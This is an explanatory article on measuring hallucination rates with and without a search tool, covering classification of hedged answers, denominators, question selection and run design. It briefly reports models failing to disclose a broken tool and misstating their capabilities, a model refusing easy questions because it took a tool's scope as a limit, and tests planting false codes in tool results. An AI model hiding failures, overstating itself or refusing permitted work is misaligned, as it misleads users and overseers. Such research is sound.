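# Measuring hallucination rates with and without a tool: study design, classification of hedged answers, and sensitivity of the reported number

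## What a hallucination rate measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false or unsupported things as fact. Researchers call such content hallucination, and a hallucination rate is the share of a model's outputs that contain it. One model can have very different rates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on the same day *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, put the model's hallucination rate at 51%. A results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2%. The rates differ because the two organisations count different failures and divide by different totals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines Artificial Analysis' rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, whereas OpenAI's figure seems to cover false claims the model makes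 about its own abilities.

That reading of OpenAI's figure is an inference. The announcement describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate its capabilities, and the table shows a fall of about that size, from 12.2%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the same model, uses a different rate, the share of responses with any factual error, measured on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. OpenAI warns that these hard cases produce far more errors than ordinary use.

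Two models' hallucination rates can be compared when both take the same test. Sol scored 92% on one test and 12.2% on another, while Astra scored 51% and 4.2%, so both tests suggest an improvement. Comparing Astra's 51% with its own 4.2% is pointless because the tests differ. Likewise, measuring a tool's effect on the rate requires keeping everything except the tool fixed.

### Answering from memory and answering with a tool

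A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, the model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is given the text so far (its context), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look anything up during this process. Whatever it has learned about Nobel prizes or case law is stored in its parameters, which hold more information about famous subjects than obscure ones.

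Models may be more likely to hallucinate when they know a little about a subject than when they know nothing. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and also about real but little-known ones. The models tended to decline to answer about the invented items and to make mistakes about the obscure ones. The team guesses that a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training text, enough for a model to attempt an answer.

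A tool is an external program, such as a web search, a calculator or a database, that the model can call while it composes a reply. For a web search, the software around the model first puts a description of the search tool into the context. The model writes a query instead of an answer, and the software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context. The model then continues predicting text from the expanded context, writing either another query or the answer.

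A search tool adds text to the model's context without changing its parameters. The model still generates its answer word by word and can ignore or garble what the search returned. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, construct an example in which the search returns an encyclopaedia entry on Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, and the model names its capital anyway. Fan and colleagues found similar errors in real outputs. Web search roughly halved the hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmark, from 60.0% to 30.2%, but the remaining errors included many claims that the cited sources did not back. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found.

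To measure a tool's effect on hallucination, researchers put the same questions to the same model twice, once without the tool (the baseline run) and once with it available (the tool-augmented run). In the tool-augmented run, the model may not use the tool, or the tool may not work. OpenAI tests the second problem by giving the model a task that would normally need a search, along with a broken search tool, and recording how often the model's final message fails to disclose that the tool was broken. Sol's rate was ten times Astra's.

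### Three failures under one name

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant output disconnected from the source sentence, to summarization, where it meant material the source document did not support, and then to almost any fluent falsehood. The older meanings stayed in use.

In the broadest sense, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. For example, a model hallucinates if it says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The criterion is factual correctness, so an answer passes if it contains nothing false.

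An answer can also fail because a particular text doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a company that misses analysts' revenue forecasts, and a summary in which the company beats them. The summary fails the criterion of faithfulness, which requires the reference text to support everything in the answer.

Citations can also be wrong, either because the source does not exist or because it does not contain what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues show a model output that describes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but the set's designers required answers that do not change over time. A reader would have to open the paper to catch this error. A missing source is easier to spot. The equivalent in programming is an instruction to install a software package that nobody ever published.

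Many answers get the same label whether they are judged on factual correctness or on faithfulness. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) identify an exception, a correct answer that adds a true detail absent from the reference. For example, if the reference answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is just "George Eliot", the reply "George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" is factually correct but unfaithful. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not.

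The difference between faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy matters when only one of the two runs has a search tool. In the baseline run, the model receives no reference text, so its answers cannot be scored for faithfulness. In the tool-augmented run, the model receives search results, which may be wrong. If it copies a false date from a web page, its answer is faithful to the source but factually incorrect. A study that checks baseline answers against the facts and tool-augmented answers against the search results measures two different quantities, and subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of the tool.

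Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring citations in both runs and applying the same test to all of them. As a result, a true claim with an untraceable source counts as a hallucination, which is defensible for legal research but odd for trivia.

Liu and colleagues recommend that every study state what it takes as the truth, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is therefore content that a model states as fact and that is false or unsupported under a criterion the study names.

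### From a question to a percentage

A published rate depends on the criterion and on how researchers pick the questions, word the prompt, run the model, label the outputs and choose which counts to divide. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it reports enough counts to show how much each choice matters. The researchers asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions.

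A hallucination rate depends first on which questions are asked. The team used 78 general questions and 64 from specialist sets, mainly on clinical knowledge and popular misconceptions. Of the questions they attempted, the models got 34.0% of the general ones and 57.4% of the specialist ones wrong, so a different mix would have produced a different overall rate from the same models.

The rate also depends on how the questions are worded. Each question appeared once in full and once with its key reference removed, so that a question naming Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Removing the reference raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The researchers also chose to include an instruction to answer accurately and concisely in every prompt.

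The settings for a run include the model version, how much reasoning the model may do, how random its word choice is, and whether it has tools. Sadi and colleagues fixed their settings before the first call. In a study of a tool's effect, only the tool should differ between the two runs, at this or any other stage of the measurement.

A classifier then labels each output. It can be a person, a rule that matches text against an answer key, a trained model, or a language model following written instructions (a judge). Sadi and colleagues used two human raters, who agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned. Many replies only asked which chief or team the user meant, and both raters marked most of these as incorrect answers, although the study's rules classed them as abstentions. An audit relabeled 247 replies, nearly all of them to the incomplete questions. Going by the published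 counts, the error rate on those questions would have been as high as 68% without the correction, instead of 52%.

Finally, a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. The 52.0% is selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Sadi and colleagues report it together with coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts, because a model can lower its selective risk by declining difficult questions. When the key reference was missing, coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. As a result, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5% of all prompts, while selective risk rose by 13 points. Both calculations use the same outputs and labels, so a report that gave only one of the two fractions would hide that they moved in opposite directions.

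### Five outcomes, two final labels

Asking for clarification is different from giving a wrong answer, and giving a wrong answer tentatively is arguably different from giving it confidently. Five outcomes cover most of a model's responses to short factual questions. The Nobel question illustrates them, with factual correctness as the criterion.

| Outcome | Example of a reply | Final label |
|---|---|---|
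| Correct | "Jon Fosse won it." | Safe |
| Correct but hedged | "I think it was Jon Fosse." | Safe |
| Wrong | "Haruki Murakami won it." | Unsafe |
| Wrong but hedged | "Possibly Haruki Murakami." | Depends on the study's rule |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Safe |

A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain. An abstention is a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a request for clarification, given without any answer. In the final labels, "unsafe" means that an output counts as a hallucination in the rate, and "safe" means that it does not. Neither label refers to danger.

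Studies disagree on the fourth row. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, class a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination, on the ground that the model has not presented it as fact. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition that uses the benchmark's verified answers, contain this rule too, which puts "Possibly Haruki Murakami" in the same category as "I don't know". Sadi and colleagues instead score the content of any reply that commits to a candidate answer, and code the hedging separately.

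The HalluScore rule follows from defining a hallucination as something stated as fact. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. However, a user who reads "possibly Murakami" still gets the wrong name, and a developer could lower a model's rate just by training it to write "I think" more often.

How much a hedge should count depends partly on whether it helps predict that an answer is wrong. It helps a little in the data of Sadi and colleagues, where hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so even the lenient rule, which excludes hedged errors, leaves most errors in the count. Applying that rule to the complete questions would lower the error rate from 39.1% to about 30%.

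The choice of rule changes the rate by nine points, which is a large effect for a decision many readers will never notice. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by recording all five outcomes before grouping them into safe and unsafe, because anyone can then calculate the rate under either rule.

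## Choosing the questions, the unit and the denominator

The five outcomes suit a question such as "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" because the reply contains a single claim. A biography of Jon Fosse might contain forty claims, some of them false. Before computing a rate, a researcher has to decide whether to count false claims, responses that contain a false claim, or questions that led to such a response.

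### Claims, responses and questions

If a response makes twenty claims and one is false, the hallucination rate is 5% per claim and 100% per response. The per-claim rate suits a reader deciding how far to trust a sentence picked at random, while the per-response rate suits a lawyer estimating how often a memo will need correcting.

Longer answers raise the per-response hallucination rate even if the model is just as accurate claim by claim. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

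| Claims per response | Flawed responses if 1% of claims are false | Flawed responses if 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |

A search tool that leads a model to write more can thus raise the per-response rate while every sentence stays as reliable as before.

In practice, errors cluster within responses. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the publications all wrong. If ten responses of twenty claims each contain ten false claims in total, the per-claim error rate is 5% however those claims are distributed. But the share of responses with an error is 100% if each response contains one false claim, and only 10% if a single response contains all ten.

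Per-claim rates have a different weakness in that padding lowers them. Suppose a model makes four claims without search, one of them false, and twenty with search, two of them false. Its per-claim rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the reader sees two false claims instead of one. Reporting the average number of false claims per response would show this increase.

A per-claim rate also depends on the averaging method, because pooling claims across responses gives long responses more weight. If one response has one false claim out of two and another has one out of eighteen, pooling gives 2 out of 20, or 10%, while averaging the two responses' rates gives 28%.

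Per-claim counting takes a lot of work, because someone has to split each response into claims and check them. Fan and colleagues check only a sample of the claims. Counting by response is simpler, and Artificial Analysis does this on a benchmark of legal work built by the company Harvey. A document that passes every grading criterion still scores zero if it contains one material hallucination. If the rule also counted immaterial hallucinations, almost any long document would probably fail over some trivial error.

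Counting by question differs from counting by response only when a study asks each question several times. If a model answers a question wrongly in one of five tries, its per-response rate on that question is 20%. Its per-question rate is 100% if any wrong answer counts, and 0% if most of the answers must be wrong.

Repeating questions is most useful with small sets. In *AA-Omniscience*, the paper behind the Artificial Analysis test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked every model 6,000 questions once each, because ten repetitions with a sample of models had given nearly identical scores. Random variation between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be almost four times as large with 400 similar questions.

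### Three denominators for the same answers

When a study asks short questions once each, the three units are the same, so the choice of denominator matters more. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 400 questions from memory, then answers the same questions with a search tool available.

| Outcome | Baseline run | Tool-augmented run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 228 |
| Correct but hedged | 20 | 32 |
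| Wrong | 120 | 50 |
| Wrong but hedged | 50 | 60 |
| Abstention | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

If hedged wrong answers count as wrong, the baseline run has 170 wrong answers and the tool-augmented run has 110. Three denominators are common.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Baseline run | Tool-augmented run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 170/400 = 42.5% | 110/400 = 27.5% | −15.0 points |
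| Attempted answers (selective risk) | 170/340 = 50.0% | 110/370 = 29.7% | −20.3 points |
| All non-correct responses | 170/230 = 73.9% | 110/140 = 78.6% | +4.7 points |

With search, the model gives 90 more correct answers and 60 fewer wrong ones, but a study that divided by non-correct responses would report a higher hallucination rate.

The rate among non-correct responses depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to abstentions. Search reduced wrong answers by 35%, from 170 to 110, but halved abstentions, from 60 to 30, so the ratio rose from 2.8 to 3.7. With 30 abstentions, the rate would have fallen only if there had been fewer than 85 wrong answers.

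The two percentages are also calculated over different sets of questions. The baseline figure covers the 230 questions that the model failed to answer correctly from memory, and the tool-augmented figure covers the 140 that it failed with search. Those 140 probably include the hardest in the set, where a misleading web page or a half-relevant result can easily lead the model to a wrong answer. A higher rate on them doesn't show that the model has become more willing to guess.

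Selective risk has a milder form of the same problem because its denominator, the number of questions attempted, rises from 340 in the baseline run to 370 with search. Coverage, the share of the 400 questions attempted, rises from 85% to 92.5%. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the all-questions rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 0.85 × 50.0% = 42.5% in the baseline run and 0.925 × 29.7% = 27.5% with search. Only the all-questions rate has the same denominator in both runs, so it is the safest main figure to report for a tool's effect.

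The all-questions rate needs to be reported with accuracy, because a model can lower it by abstaining more often, without answering more questions correctly. Suppose the model had no search tool but abstained wherever it hedged in the baseline run. It would give 120 wrong answers instead of 170, and the all-questions rate would fall from 42.5% to 30.0%, which is most of the improvement that search brought. But it would also lose 20 correct answers, so accuracy would drop from 42.5% to 37.5%, whereas search raised it to 65%.

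### AA-Omniscience and the rate among non-correct responses

AA-Omniscience, on which GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, uses the number of non-correct responses as the denominator of that rate. Jackson and colleagues drew the test's original questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

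A grading model then gives each response one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a standing for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the measures are:

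- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is useful to know, especially for a model that must decide for itself when to search, but the rate is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. On the original test, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to 120%, so they can't both be shares of all questions.

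Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not correct gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For GPT-5, this is 81% × 61%, or about 49%. The net score is accuracy minus this share, so subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the same figure. On the current version of the test, v1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46, so the model answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32% of responses that were not correct gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, about three times the share of all questions it answers wrongly.

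Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these figures imply that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it is wrong more than four times as often. The lowest hallucination rate on v1.1 is 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Changing the denominator sometimes reverses the order of two models. On the original test in mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a hallucination rate of 36% and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had 28%. But Opus answered 47% of the questions correctly and GLM only 25%, so Opus gave wrong answers to 19% of all questions and GLM to 21%. Leaving partial answers aside, about 29% of Opus's attempted answers were wrong, compared with about 46% of GLM's.

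A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 64% for xAI's Grok 4, two older models. Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, while Grok 4 gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, which is valuable if a person or a search tool can take over those questions.

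A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, a limitation they point out. No model came close to declining them all; the two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%.

Partial answers count only in the denominator, so they lower the rate just as abstentions do. If a stricter grader changed 20 correct answers in the constructed baseline run to "partially correct" for lack of detail, the model would look less accurate, but its hallucination rate would fall from 73.9% to 68.0% (170/250).

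Leaving partial answers out of the denominator would raise the rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the test, describes the denominator as incorrect answers and abstentions and doesn't mention partial answers. It also gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Partial answers on about 6% of questions would explain the difference, though one of the figures may have been out of date.

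Figures from different dates may not be comparable either. Artificial Analysis replaced the test's grading model on 6 August 2026, and reports that this changed its overall index, which combines several tests, by less than a point for most models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then revised the questions in October. Astra's 51% dates from September, so it was measured on the original questions and shouldn't go in a table beside Fable 5.1's 69%.

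### Which questions to ask

How much a tool can help depends on the questions, most clearly on whether they concern events after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. On such events the model can only guess or abstain unless it searches. Suppose we add 100 questions about them to the constructed example. From memory the model gets 60 wrong and declines 40, and with search it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Search would then lower the all-questions rate from 46% to 24%, a benefit of 22 points instead of 15. The benefit is real, but much of it reflects how recent the questions are, and a different mix would give a different figure.

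A study of how search affects mistakes about things the model could have known should use questions whose answers were public and settled before the model's training cut-off. If the study tests several models, the answers should predate the earliest cut-off. Jackson and colleagues estimate when each question first became answerable, and fewer than 2% of the original questions date from 2025.

Settled answers matter in the tool-augmented run too. If the answer key names the person who held an office in 2024, a model that searches in 2026 may return the current holder and be marked wrong. The tool then appears to have caused the error, when the actual cause is an outdated answer key.

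Ambiguous questions produce false errors in both runs. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to revise or discard them. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

Models answering from memory are more likely to get obscure questions wrong, which leaves more errors for a search tool to correct. How many it corrects depends on whether it can find and open a page that contains the answer. The unreadable PDF files in the tests by Fan and colleagues illustrate how a question that is easy for a librarian can be nearly impossible for a particular search tool. A study that uses only obscure questions measures the benefit of search where the model's memory is weakest, so its result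 is weak evidence of how much search helps with everyday questions.

Questions about invented items, such as a research paper that nobody wrote, test something different from questions about real ones because they have no true answer. Any reply that supplies details is wrong, and the right response is to decline or to point out that the item doesn't seem to exist. If both of those count as abstentions, selective risk is 100% whenever the model attempts any answer, and the rate among non-correct responses equals the all-questions rate. A single percentage that combines invented and real items is therefore hard to interpret, and reporting separate rates takes no extra work.

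Many test designers choose questions that models get wrong. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) contains 4,326 questions. Its question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Jackson and colleagues likewise tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. Selecting questions this way provides plenty of errors to study, but the resulting rate does not estimate how often a model errs in normal use. The selection may also put the models used in it at a disadvantage compared with later models.

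Selecting questions because the model got them wrong can distort a comparison with and without a tool even more. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 170 questions that the model got wrong in the baseline run and asks them again with search. The baseline hallucination rate on these questions is 100% by construction. But a model's answers vary between runs, so it might get 30 of the 170 right on a second try from memory. That alone would lower the rate to 82%, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the 18-point drop to search. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the questions with a different model, or by discarding the run used to select them and doing a new baseline run.

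SimpleQA also becomes too easy when a model can search the web. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly from memory, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version of the model with web search. SimpleQA's designers estimated that about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers or similar defects, so a model scoring in the high nineties has almost no room to improve. The set can still show that search beats memory on short factual questions, but it is little help in distinguishing a good search tool from an excellent one. It also gives little information about how search affects answers to questions that require more than looking up one fact.

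If the questions are public, the model may have trained on them, which helps both runs. A search tool may also find the answer key online, which helps only the run with the tool. Artificial Analysis guards against this on one of its coding benchmarks by scoring an attempt zero if a scanner flags it for looking up the solution. A study of web search could similarly record the pages the model opens and exclude any that reproduce the test.

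When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had already published, and it released a new public sample with v1.1. At the launch of v1.1, 86 models had almost the same net scores on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so the public sample is representative. This comparison came too early to show whether publishing the questions will help later models answer them.

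The same revision removed saturated questions, which models had largely stopped getting wrong, added new ones, corrected faulty ones, and cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000. Most models' net scores dropped, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in the questions rather than to any decline in the models.

The constructed example shows why this happens. Suppose the researcher removes 100 of the 400 questions, all so easy that the model gets them right in both runs. The numbers of wrong answers and abstentions stay the same.

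| Measure | Baseline, 400 questions | Tool, 400 questions | Baseline, 300 questions | Tool, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, share of all questions | 42.5% | 27.5% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Wrong, share of attempted answers | 50.0% | 29.7% | 70.8% | 40.7% |
| Wrong, share of non-correct responses | 73.9% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 78.6% |
| Net score | 0.0 | 37.5 | −33.3 | 16.7 |

Removing easy questions lowers both net scores. It also increases the apparent benefit of search, measured by the all-questions rate, from 15 to 20 points, although the model and the tool haven't changed. The relative benefit is still a 35% reduction in wrong answers. The rate among non-correct responses doesn't change either, because it excludes correct answers. That makes this rate useful for a leaderboard that replaces its easy questions from time to time, although the questions that Artificial Analysis added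 and corrected could still have shifted its published rates.

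## Running the same prompts with and without the tool

It is hard to keep everything except the tool the same in the baseline and tool-augmented runs, because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour and a provider can change a model without notice.

### Setting up the two runs

The researcher first freezes the exact wording of the questions, the instructions and the tool's description, along with the answer key and the rules for scoring and retries. In the coding tasks of *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), changing just the verb in a request from "write" to "discuss" could make a model reply in plain text instead of calling a tool.

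The next step is to fix the model version. A dated identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one release, but a bare name such as claude-opus-5 does not show whether the provider has changed what is behind it. A study that has only the bare name should therefore report its run dates as part of the result.

Both runs also need the same reasoning effort and the same sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choice is. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the effort setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high with a search tool available. The computation used per correct response almost tripled, but accuracy changed by little more than a point.

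Giving both runs the same length limit can be unfair, because a model with a tool has to fit its tool calls as well as its answer within the limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave open-weight models tools for answering chemistry questions, and Microsoft's Phi-4 reached the limit in 22% of its attempts. Quadrupling the limit cut that to 2%. The limit should be high enough that the model rarely reaches it in either run.

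The researcher then sends the two versions of each question close together in time, varying which goes first, instead of finishing one run before starting the other.

Repeating each prompt shows how much the answers vary on their own, which they do even with the randomness turned off. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set their models to pick the most likely next word every time, yet repeating a test changed up to 7% of the answers to multiple-choice questions and 49% of the answers in one test on financial tables. When they processed questions one at a time, two runs gave identical answers, so the variation probably comes from how servers batch requests. Running the baseline twice shows how many questions change label without any tool, and researchers can compare that number with how many change when the tool is added.

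The researcher also logs each search query, the results, the pages the model opens, any error messages and whether the model hit a limit. Without a log, a model that ignored good search results looks the same as one that searched for the wrong thing. In an example from *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a model had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive.

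### How much a result can drift in four days

Interleaving the runs with and without the tool guards against changes over time, which can be large. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable throughout, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, August 2026) tested how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repeats a false claim that reaches it through a tool. Each conversation asked for the colour code of a made-up item, and the model could reply with one of three codes or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in the earlier messages. On 9 August, when the wrong code appeared in a tool result, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials. When it appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages, the model repeated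 it in none of the 22 trials that could be scored.

Bronder repeated the comparison on 13 August with the same settings. The model again ignored the code in the assistant's message, but it repeated the code from the tool result in only 7 of 24 trials (29%), down from 58%. Chance may explain the fall, since two reasonable tests disagree about whether it is statistically significant. The new trials also used new item names, and Anthropic may have changed how it ran the model. Bronder could not tell which of these caused the fall.

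If a researcher had collected the first set of answers without a safety tool and the second set with it, the tool would have appeared to halve the error rate even if it had no effect. If the researcher had alternated the two conditions on both days, any change in the model would have affected them about equally. Bronder alternated the conditions in a third study on 14 August, running matched trials next to each other and putting each condition first half the time.

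Bronder also had a run in which the model could check the code with a reliable lookup tool. Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 conversations, and every final answer was correct. Bronder does not attribute the difference between this result and the 14 wrong answers out of 24 to the tool, because the run took place separately, before the first study, and its prompt also invited the model to verify the code and described the option to abstain in different words. A causal estimate would require running both conditions side by side with the same wording. Even then, it would apply only to a tool that, unlike web search, is free to use and always right.

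The model arguably made no mistake in repeating the planted code, since it had no evidence that the code was wrong. Those answers meet the criterion of faithfulness but not that of factual correctness.

### The tool's description is part of the prompt

The prompts in the two runs can never be quite identical because, as *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) explains, a model given a tool generates its reply from the tool's description as well as the question. The description can change the answer even when the model never calls the tool.

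In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models 500 easy questions, both without a tool and with one that could not help. For example, they paired "What is the capital of Australia?" with a tool that looked up place data such as current populations. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with the useless tool available.

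The loss varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 99.6% to 100%. In one case, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

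A refusal of this kind counts as an abstention. On harder questions, where the model would otherwise have guessed wrongly, such refusals would lower the hallucination rate without the tool supplying any information. A general web search tool probably causes fewer of these refusals than a weather lookup, since almost any question falls within its scope, but Paturi and colleagues did not test one.

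Telling the models that the tool was optional and did not limit their general knowledge recovered most of the lost answers. It raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4% and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. But it also reduced how often OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used a tool on questions that needed one, from 94.4% to 72.4%. A study that adds such an instruction therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the instruction.

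The description also affects how often a model uses a helpful tool. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rewrote their description of a chemistry tool, Phi-4 went from calling it in 50% of attempts to calling it in 94%. A tool may also change the length and tone of answers, which is a good reason to record word counts and hedges in both runs.

### Extra runs that separate the causes

The difference between the baseline and tool-augmented runs combines the effects of the tool's description, the model's decision to call the tool, the information the tool returns and the model's processing of that information. Extra runs on the same questions can separate these effects. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for several kinds of question, including chemistry and financial tables. In the chemistry test, the tool returns the correct answer whenever the model calls it properly. In the financial tables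 test, it returns rows, columns and calculations that the model must combine.

| Run | Phi-4, chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B, financial tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 57% | 46% | 55% |
| Tool that always returns "no information" | 51% | 33% | 19% |
| Working tool | 75% | 94% | 22% |
| Tool's report pasted into the prompt | 98% | 99% | Not run |

The empty tool, which has a description and a calling procedure but supplies no information, lowered Phi-4's chemistry score by six points. Making the tool work added 24 points. Pasting the tool's report into the prompt added another 23, mainly because Phi-4 had called the working tool in only half of its attempts. Comparing only the scores without the tool (57%) and with the working tool (75%) would therefore underestimate how useful the information was.

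On financial tables, Llama did far worse with a working tool than with none. It did about as badly with a tool that returned nothing, so misleading information was not the main cause. In 61% of its attempts on tables, Llama kept calling tools until it ran out of budget. Switching to Llama's native format for tool calls cut this to 8%.

An empty result, especially from a search engine, can itself affect a model's answer. A model that searches for an obscure paper and finds nothing may conclude that the paper doesn't exist and decline to answer. Xie and colleagues grouped unanswerable questions by the evidence that search had found. Models abstained on about 90% or more of them when all the evidence suggested there was no answer, and on fewer than 20% when all of it seemed to support one. A study of web search could therefore add a run in which the tool returns real pages on an unrelated subject,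 to test whether "no results" itself has an effect.

Another option is to force the model to use the tool on every question, which measures the effect of search even on questions the model would otherwise answer from memory. Many providers offer a setting that requires a tool call. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead rejected the first answer that came without a call, with uneven results. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B then called the chemistry tool in 99% of attempts, up from 84%, but Phi-4 reached only 77% and Llama 3.1 8B only 91%. Researchers therefore have to check the log to confirm that the model called the tool on every question in a forced run.

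When pasting retrieved text into the prompt, the researcher should use exactly what the tool returned in the tool-augmented run. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of using a different search. The position of the text may matter as well. In Bronder's third study, the planted code appeared either in a tool result or as ordinary text in the user's message, and the model was instructed to inspect both places. Opus 5 repeated the code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the message. Pasted text can evidently influence the model as much as a tool result does, though with rates this close to 100% the study could hardly have detected an advantage for either.

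### Why to compare by whether the tool was offered

In most tool-augmented runs, the model decides when to search. Comparing the answers for which it searched with those for which it did not can therefore be misleading. The model tends to search when it is unsure, so the searched group contains more of the hard questions and may have a higher error rate even if search helps a great deal.

The comparison should include every question in both runs, whether or not the model used the tool, so that it measures the effect of making the tool available. Medical researchers do the same when they analyse patients according to the treatment they were offered, even if some never took it.

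If offering the tool makes no difference on questions where the model doesn't use it, the effect on the questions where it does is the all-questions effect divided by the share of questions on which the model used the tool. In the constructed example, offering search lowered the all-questions rate by 15 points, or 60 wrong answers out of 400. Suppose the model searched on 240 questions, or 60% of them. Under this assumption, the whole improvement came from those 240 questions, and 60 out of 240 is 25 points.

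effect where the model used the tool = effect of offering the tool ÷ share of questions on which the model used it

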